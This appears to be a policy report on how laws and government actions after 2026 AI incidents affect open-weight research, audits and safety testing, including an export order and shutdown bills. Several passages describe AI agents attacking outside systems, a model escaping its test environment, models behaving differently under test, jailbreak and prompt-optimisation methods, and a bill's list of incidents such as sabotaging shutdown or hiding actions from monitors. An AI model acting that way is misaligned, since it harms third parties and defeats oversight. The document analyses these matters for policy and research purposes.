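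An early official request would have hindered this work. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, asked Purdue University to remove details of the worm from its computers, fearing that somebody would write a worse one. The request had no legal force, and Purdue's Eugene Spafford and other researchers soon published detailed analyses that administrators could use to close the holes the worm had exploited.

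The Defense Department's research agency then paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a response centre, now called the CERT Coordination Center. The centre took reports of attacks and software flaws, helped people recover, and passed on warnings. Like NASA, it had no power to punish anyone. Many researchers came to think that it kept flaws secret for too long, and in 1993 some began publishing what they found on a mailing list. In 2000 the centre promised to publish most flaws 45 days after somebody reported them, whether or not the software's maker had fixed them.

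Prosecutors charged Morris under a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers. A court convicted him in 1990 and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. Members of Congress proposed new laws against computer viruses, but none passed at the time. Congress was under less pressure to pass one quickly because prosecutors already had a law to use. Prosecutors had no such law in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by post. But the 1986 law also did some harm to safety work. An appeal court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove Morris intended any damage, and security researchers spent decades worrying that the law might cover them.

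### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Four conditions might explain why these responses did so little harm to safety work. The table compares them with AI in 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear power, 1979 | Airlines, 1974 | Computer networks, 1988 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few operators, all known | Yes | Yes for airlines, but many pilots | No | Only for the strongest models |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
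| Investigators ready | Yes | Yes | Yes, informally | Yes, but by invitation |
| Operators lose from one another's accidents | Strongly | Yes | Somewhat | Unclear |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but the worm suggests that neither a small number of operators nor a physical hazard is essential. In all three cases, capable people quickly agreed on what had gone wrong, and it is harder to blame research for a disaster once everyone knows that a valve stuck or a pilot misunderstood an instruction.

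AI meets this condition only partly. METR could reconstruct how agents attacked Hugging Face because the agents' messages and reasoning were recorded. But researchers still don't know exactly how training produced the behaviour, and they have no technical fix comparable to a better valve.

METR and AISI are capable of investigating AI systems, but they need permission to do so. They can't demand records or question witnesses under oath, as the National Transportation Safety Board can when it investigates American air crashes.

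Few companies can train the strongest models, so an inspection body like INPO could cover nearly all of them, though not everyone who downloads open weights. The anonymity that helped pilots would also be harder to provide, because a report about an unreleased model would often reveal which company had built it. Groups representing pilots, controllers and aircraft owners agreed to recommend NASA's system to their members after the FAA made changes that kept airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. With thousands of flights a day, the reports were still useful without those details, but an AI report might not be useful without the model's name or capabilities.

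The financial incentive is the most doubtful. American power companies in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so they could share safety information without losing customers to one another, and they could usually charge their customers for extra precautions. AI developers compete for the same customers and investors. A company might gain business when an accident delays a rival's model, unless the accident is bad enough to frighten people away from the whole industry. OpenAI lost time after the Hugging Face attack because it paused part of its training, but its competitors didn't have to stop.

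## How can AI rules reach open research, interpretability and testing?

Most of the laws that could stop AI safety research don't mention it. Some would keep models from researchers by limiting who may publish or download the weights. Others could make ordinary tests an offence, because testers do many of the same things as hackers and criminals. Several of these laws long predate 2026, so a prosecutor or a nervous company could rely on them after an incident without waiting for a new law. So far, researchers have reported fear of such laws much more often than actual prosecutions.

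### Limits and liability on open weights

A government can ban the publication of model weights or hold publishers responsible for what other people do with them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, took the second approach. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, and the state could have sued those who didn't. The duty extended to modified copies unless someone else had spent at least $10 million retraining the model. Removing safeguards costs far less than that, so a company that published its weights would have stayed responsible for copies without safeguards.

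An early version of the bill also required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which nobody can do once the weights are public. After objections, the bill's sponsor limited this to copies the developer controlled. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still predicted serious damage to universities. No university could afford to train a model that the bill covered, so any damage would have been indirect, from companies no longer publishing theirs. Meta's largest open model at the time took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, well under half the bill's threshold, although later ones would probably have passed it. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster for researchers.

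Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The veto left it unclear whether companies would have stopped publishing model weights under the bill. Two months earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, had recommended that the federal government gather evidence on open models and keep the option of restricting them later. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* calls this a "monitor approach".

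An alarming event prompted Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, whereas no AI disaster prompted SB 1047. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable open-weight model, and American technology shares had fallen sharply. The bill would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, according to Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). It would also ban joint research with many Chinese organisations, according to the summary in AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. TechInformed (2025) concluded that an American who downloaded DeepSeek's model could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

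On that reading, the bill would treat a student looking for hidden flaws in a Chinese model the same as a company building a product on it. It would also have stopped Hugging Face from using a Chinese model to defend itself in July 2026. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would also hurt American technical leadership. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and it had gone no further by June 2026, according to its entry on wtfvote.us. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

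American officials took up Chinese open models again in 2026. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how some of them suggested export controls and other restrictions, and how the chip maker Nvidia and a new lobby group for small technology companies campaigned against the idea. On August 5, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House would leave open models out of its voluntary safety review. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include them after all. It still hadn't published its framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell, among other things, which models the framework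 covers.

Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) goes further, proposing to let the leading companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly publish open versions of their models, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. So after a summer of alarming incidents, sellers' interests protected open research to some extent, at least for American models.

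Two of the bills that legislators released in early December 2026 could restrict open weights without singling them out, though neither has passed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for an attack and stop it, but one that has published the weights can't. If developers were liable for every copy, publishing weights would become much riskier than selling access, even if the model was no more dangerous than its rivals.

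### The case against publishing

The best argument for restricting open weights is still that a developer can't recall them or keep their safeguards in place. People can sometimes remove the safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy describes a Chinese model with its safeguards removed that answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic, though he doesn't report whether the answer would have worked. Cybersecurity researchers have also seen an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, escape its test environment, but it didn't break into anyone else's computers.

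MacCarthy thinks a general ban on open models would be "a terrible idea", but he wants the government to test them and ban those that fail. Opponents reply that people around the world copy published weights within minutes, so a ban would stop only Americans who obey it. He answers that most people need a platform such as Hugging Face to find a large model and rented servers to run it, and American law applies to both. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks controls can work if officials apply them at the right points.

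This would probably keep a banned model away from ordinary businesses. But academics use the same platforms and have more to lose from breaking the law than criminals do, so the ban would stop them more reliably than the people it was meant to stop. Losing a few experiments would be acceptable if the model could really help someone start a pandemic, but that loss is much harder to justify if the model failed because it writes insecure code or repeats Chinese propaganda.

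MacCarthy also argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models, since some companies let customers retrain them. The comparison with open models is weak, because a company that offers retraining can see what its customers are doing and close their accounts.

A government could also delay publication instead of forbidding it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in stages, depending on how safe they have proved to be. It cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If open models were a year behind and a rule added six months of testing, outside researchers would be working on systems 18 months behind the best closed ones instead of 12. The extra delay would be a minor problem for someone studying how models store facts, which has probably changed little,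 but a serious one for someone studying behaviour that appeared only in the newest models.

### What outsiders can learn without the weights

A researcher without the weights can still send prompts to a model and read the answers, which auditors call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this isn't enough to judge whether a model is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access from several deeper kinds.

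| Access | What the outsider gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts | Finding failures that the tester's own prompts trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as how likely the model rated other answers | Spotting answers that it nearly gave |
| White-box | The weights, the design and all the internal activity | Interpretability, stronger attacks and retraining |
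| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code and the developer's own test results | Learning how a behaviour arose |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether any prompt can get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. With black-box access, she has to guess at prompts and see which ones work. If she has the weights, she can calculate how changing each word would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, make the most promising change and repeat the process thousands of times. This can find strange prompts that nobody would have thought of. If she still finds nothing, she has better evidence that the model is safe than she would get from guessing.

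A model might refuse to discuss nerve agents because it knows nothing about them or because its developer trained it to refuse, and the refusal looks the same from outside either way. A tester with the weights can briefly retrain the model on a few harmless chemistry questions and see whether it then reveals detailed knowledge of nerve agents. This matters because someone who stole the weights could do the same.

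Interpretability research suffers most when researchers lose access to a model's weights. Suppose they suspect that a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. With the weights, they can look for internal activity that appears in tests but not in ordinary use, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Researchers who can only chat with the model can make the test more realistic, but they can't check whether the model still detected it.

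However, many useful audits need only black-box access, which lets an auditor send prompts and read the responses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the legal minimum, with deeper access where an audit needs it. Prompts test the system that people use, the same method works on any model, and the developer doesn't have to risk a leak of its weights. Prompting is a good way for a regulator to find out whether a chatbot gives children dangerous advice. Black-box access is least useful for rare failures and for models that behave differently under test, which are the problems that worried people in the summer of 2026. Outsiders also can't send prompts to a model that its developer uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

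In practice, outsiders mostly get the access at the bottom of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports that their access is often limited to sending prompts and depends on the developer's discretion, while access to a model's internals, training data or code is "highly limited". Testers may also have too little time for a thorough assessment. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies still increasingly cite outside tests as evidence that their models are safe. It proposes three standard levels of access, the deepest of which might suit a model with a sudden jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. If companies stated the level of access in their reports, readers could at least judge how much weight to give an outside test.

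All of this is documented, but it isn't evidence that a law harmed research, because no law took the access away. New rules could increase access. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, as Hashim and colleagues report. The other two serious bills, MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations for testing, which under FRONTIER would need a government licence (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). These testers might well see far more than outsiders do now. A university laboratory without a licence would still depend on the companies' goodwill, and a company that had already let official testers in might see less reason to admit anyone else.

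### Computer-misuse law

In most countries it is a crime to enter a computer system without permission. The American version is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It also lets victims sue, so a company could use it against a tester even if prosecutors didn't bring charges. Whether it covers a tester depends on what counts as permission. If breaking a website's rules cancels a person's permission to use it, a researcher who breaks them by opening a second account to test a chatbot could be committing a crime.

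In 2016, a group of American academics sued because they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They wanted to test whether job websites discriminated by race or sex by creating false profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. Nobody had charged them, but they argued that the risk was holding back their research. In 2020, a federal judge decided that breaking a public website's terms wasn't a crime under the act. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in a different case the next year. It treated access as either permitted or not, but didn't decide whether a written rule is enough to deny access or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

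Under these decisions, someone who types clever prompts into an account they're allowed to use is probably safe, though a judge could treat a safety filter as a gate. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits. It also defines the research as looking for security flaws, and a model that misleads its users may not count as having one.

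The more serious risk now comes from agents. In AISI's test, the staff were entitled to use Claude Mythos 5, but the people it attacked hadn't agreed to the test. The act generally requires intent, and a tester who told an agent to attack a practice target presumably didn't intend it to attack a stranger. But if the same tester had seen similar agents attack strangers before and still connected the next one to the internet, a court might be less forgiving. The computer-access suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may settle some of these questions.

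No well-known case exists of prosecutors charging anyone for good-faith testing of an AI model, so the harm from this route mostly comes from testers' fear of prosecution. A new law could change that if it made people liable for an agent's intrusions regardless of intent. The SAFE AI Act would place liability on developers, but if a developer had to pay for accidents during other people's tests, it would have a good reason to let fewer outsiders test its models.

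### Copyright law on digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of people who copied films and music, but software is copyrighted too. The law has already delayed protective research. In 2001 the recording industry warned the computer scientist Edward Felten that he might face legal action if he presented a paper on weaknesses in a system for protecting music. His team withdrew the paper, went to court, and presented it at another conference four months after withdrawing it.

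Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Copyright Office. For the 2024 decision, petitioners asked the Office to exempt research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The exemption would have covered tests of whether a model produces sexually explicit material or infringes copyright. Security research was already exempt, but it was unclear whether these tests counted as security research. NTIA supported the request.

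Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress did. Perlmutter agreed that the research was important but found that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports. An exemption from copyright law couldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account on its own service.

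The refusal still helped researchers somewhat, because the Copyright Office accepted that common methods of AI research don't by themselves violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* credits this clarification to the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group. In *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024), Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, said companies had often used the law to scare off security researchers. He said good-faith testers could now use the methods the Office had named without that fear.

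The clarification helps people who test a model over the internet more than people who want its weights. Some phones and cars contain encrypted AI models, and a researcher who broke the encryption to study one would be getting around a digital lock in the ordinary sense. She could rely on the security exemption if she was looking for a way to hack the device, but perhaps not if she wanted to know how the model made its decisions. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. This law currently seems among the least threatening of those that might hinder AI testing, and the 2024 request at least made that clearer.

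### Child-abuse-image law

A company that wants to stop its image generator from making sexual images of children needs to know whether the generator can make them. The obvious test is to request one, but if the safeguards fail, the tester may have produced an illegal image and the company may possess it. Most crimes that testers imitate require a real victim or target, so testers can stay within the law by simulating one, but in this case producing or possessing the output can itself be a crime.

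American law makes this harder by treating similar images differently. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), explains that the Constitution protects some AI-generated sexual images of children as speech but not others, such as fake pornography of real teenage girls. An image of an entirely invented child may be legal unless a court finds it obscene. A tester can't know in advance which kind the model will produce, or whether an invented face will resemble a real child from its training data.

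Federal law gives a narrow defence to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy or report them. This defence is little use for testing. If a model's safeguards fail once in every 2,000 attempts, testers would need about 6,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure. Those attempts would produce three illegal images on average, which is too many for the defence to apply. The defence also covers only possession, and testers would be making the images.

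Testers can instead look for indirect signs, such as whether a model can produce both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, since it may then be able to combine them. This test can't show whether the safeguards work, because the model might still reliably refuse to combine them. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, tells companies to imitate real offenders' methods "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". The law also restricts research on models that resist being retrained to produce illegal images, because researchers would need such images to check whether the resistance holds.

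Pfefferkorn, now at Stanford, argues that the risk of prosecution deters companies from rigorous testing. In a New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes her proposal that Congress protect testers. This is the clearest conflict between an existing law and a safety test, because the law forbids the most direct version of the test. But the evidence that the law has changed what companies do is mostly Pfefferkorn's account of their fears, and no prosecution of a good-faith tester is widely known.

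In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced a sexualised image of two girls who looked about 12 to 16. After a user asked for an apology, Grok's account posted one calling the image a failure of safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. Better testing might have caught the problem. But fear of prosecution for such testing explains at most a small part of the failure, because xAI could lawfully have tested how readily Grok undressed adults, which users were getting it to do on a huge scale.

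If a legislature responded to such an incident by increasing the penalties, researchers would also be more afraid to test models. British law covers realistic synthetic images of child sexual abuse as well as photographs, and the government has tried to avoid this problem. In November 2025 it proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images. An academic or a small testing group would still need authorisation or an authorised partner.

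People who publish open models have a related worry. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers and researchers may face legal risk if other people use their models to make such images, although they can take steps to reduce it. A researcher who publishes a small image model for others to study can't see how people use it.

### Company terms and account bans

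AI companies can block outside testing without a law. Their terms of service typically forbid bypassing safeguards, and automatic systems suspend accounts that appear to be trying. A tester and a criminal may send the same prompts, so the systems can't easily distinguish them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), written by researchers who test AI systems, reports that some researchers fear account suspensions or legal action if they do this work or publish the results. It proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith testing. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but the paper argues that these are a poor substitute for such a promise because they admit too narrow a range of people, offer too little funding and let the company influence who criticises it.

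In at least one documented case, a company banned someone who was testing its model. In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. The company closed his account, then closed a second one he opened to continue. His tests concerned copyright, not dangerous capability, but the same rules would let a company remove someone who found a way to make its model write malicious code. Southen still published his results, but a researcher whose experiment needed months of steady access would have lost more.

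Companies could tighten researchers' access quickly after an incident. Facebook closed much of its data to researchers within weeks of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and OpenAI restricted research access to the model involved in the Hugging Face attack. A government can also cause a loss of access indirectly. In June 2026, an export order barred foreign nationals from two Claude models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

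A researcher's best protection against losing access to a model is to have already downloaded its weights. If a government restricted open weights after an incident, researchers would depend more on hosted models just when companies had the most reason to limit access to them. A survey of AI testers, like the one that counted ruined Twitter projects, would show how often companies already limit access. Without such a survey, the harm is hard to measure, because a closed account leaves no court record and the researcher may choose another topic.

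## What did governments do after the AI incidents of 2026?

Governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026 mostly with proposals. By early December, Congress hadn't passed any of the main federal bills on advanced AI. In June, a Commerce Department order had cut off two models from their users, but the department reversed it after 18 days. Several states had stronger laws in force or about to take effect, but legislators had passed them before the summer's attacks.

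The table sorts the main American responses by what they restrict.

| Response | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 12) | Access to released models, including by the developer's own foreign staff | Lifted on June 30 |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (June 26) | Release | Ended; the public got access later |
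| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Use of released systems after a serious incident; also requires reports | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training, internal use and release in an emergency; also requires audits and reports | In a House committee, with a revision announced |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use before government tests; also adds liability | Discussion draft |
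| Senate hearing (September 30) | Nothing | Held |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI | Nothing, unless OpenAI loses or settles | Undecided |

Only the measures in the first two rows of the table changed what anyone could do with a model, and both affected who could use a finished one. No law or order in the table has yet stopped a company from training a model or using it internally, although an unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. None of the measures aims to ban safety testing, and none singles out open weights.

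### The export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to approved organisations for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

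The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government restricted Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the administration. No attack had taken place. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. They were doing the work of a red team, and after the government's response, a researcher who finds a minor jailbreak next time might reasonably hesitate to report it.

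The order probably kept little dangerous capability from attackers. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it wanted its products back. But it also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after the company changed them.

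Officials still had a case for acting quickly. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability. On June 12 officials couldn't be sure that the jailbreak would stay minor. A short halt while experts checked the jailbreak might have been sensible, but a rule about nationality was an odd way to get one, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

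Some observers doubted that safety was the real motive for the order. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, as saying he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

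The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Officials had never used that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that letting someone use software over the internet wasn't an export if they received no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

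If the department's reading of the law holds, officials could do the same thing after the next alarming report without waiting for Congress. Export licensing works best on closed models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models had so far not been subject to it, because nobody can contain a model after its developer publishes it. So the order removed a closely monitored American model while anyone could still download the open-weight model Kimi.

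### Who lost access

The order made no exception for people doing protective work, and they were the first to complain. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that two days after the order, more than a hundred executives from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom wrote to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test defences before attackers learned to make full use of such models.

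Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, an older version that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations, after the US order. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. But Anthropic withdrew its invitation to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, when Anthropic already had a newer model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

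American defenders got Mythos 5 back first. In a June 26 letter, Commerce allowed a list of American "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use it. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but it didn't cover Fable 5. For two weeks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic without American citizenship or residency couldn't lawfully work on the company's newest models. It isn't publicly known how much safety work this delayed.

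Private testers in the United States lost access to Fable 5 along with every other customer, so independent testing of the public model had to wait. CAISI kept its access and continued official testing during the shutdown, comparing the old and new safeguards.

It is less clear whether foreign safety institutes lost access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the order's wording would have covered its British staff. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counts foreign safety institutes among those restricted, and argues that this weakened the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the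 Anthropic AI ban* repeats that report and adds that British government researchers had lost access to Fable 5. Neither account names AISI among the bodies cut off. Any interruption was over by late July, when AISI was running Mythos 5 with its filters switched off.

Anthropic launched a later model, Mythos 5.1, on September 1 without letting AISI test it first, although comparable American organisations had access, according to the Financial Times. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

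Anthropic hasn't explained the decision, and no known order required it. AISI's own accident in July may be part of the reason. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute had suspended its riskiest cyber tests at the time and that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations. But AISI was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late August, so its suspension can't fully explain the decision. The institute had no legal right to access Anthropic's model.

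### How the order ended

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

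Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some defenders got back a slightly less useful model.

Official safety testing benefited. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models before release, staff to work beside the testers, and a large allocation of computing power. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. A lawyer had worried, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg Government, that the order would discourage developers from cooperating with the government. It had the opposite effect on Anthropic, though the company was negotiating to get its newest products back and could hardly refuse.

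The order probably had little effect on training. Ball speculated that some people who fear human extinction might welcome it because it could slow AI development. Chatham House argues more convincingly that stopping a model around its release does nothing to slow the research behind the next one. Barring foreign staff might have delayed some of that research, but only for a few weeks.

The government also tried to influence releases by agreement. An executive order of June 2 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their strongest models before other partners got them. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't quite the best process, and the company asked for a "repeatable process" for future releases.

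Anthropic went further and asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, provided that the procedure was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Large developers have a commercial reason to want such a law, since they can plan for a published rule more easily than for an unexpected letter from the government.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. They cited the attack as an example of what the bill was for. But the posted draft is dated July 13, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out, and Hugging Face didn't disclose the break-in until July 16. The attack drew attention to an existing bill rather than inspiring it, as Kingdon's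 theory would predict.

The draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at ordinary American cloud prices. It covers such a system only if a company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. People who run or share a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes are exempt.

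The Department of Homeland Security would make these companies keep the ability to cut off users and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which could be any of the following outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
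- It hides an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or can shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

Once the department decided that such an incident had happened, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

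A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. Thirty days of defiance could cost $600 million, more than a company at the bottom of the bill's range earns from the system in a year. A fine that large seems enough to make most companies comply.

Two parts of the bill would help investigators. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did. The department could also demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which METR couldn't do when it examined the Hugging Face attack.

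The revenue test leaves a gap for new models. If a developer releases a model in February 2027, it will have earned nothing from that model in 2026, so on a literal reading the bill wouldn't apply until January 2028. By then the developer might have replaced the model. Officials could avoid this by treating successive versions as one system, or by changing the definitions, which the bill requires them to update every year. The bill as drafted would still not cover a model that the developer never offers to anyone else.

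The bill's effect on open weights is also uncertain. The bill requires a company to be able to shut its system down, but doesn't specify whether this includes copies that other people have downloaded. California's SB 1047 had the same problem until its sponsor narrowed it. Few companies that publish weights are likely to earn $500 million from a single system, so the question might not matter much at first. But when officials update the definitions, the bill directs them to consider how developers distribute their weights.

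The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he can introduce it again. Its prospects will then be better, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post there.

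### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the broader of the two July bills and the only one that covers unreleased models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

Work on the bill also began before the attack. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising parts of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, narrowing its limits on state laws and sharpening its rules on auditing and reporting, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited that week's breach as a reason for the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

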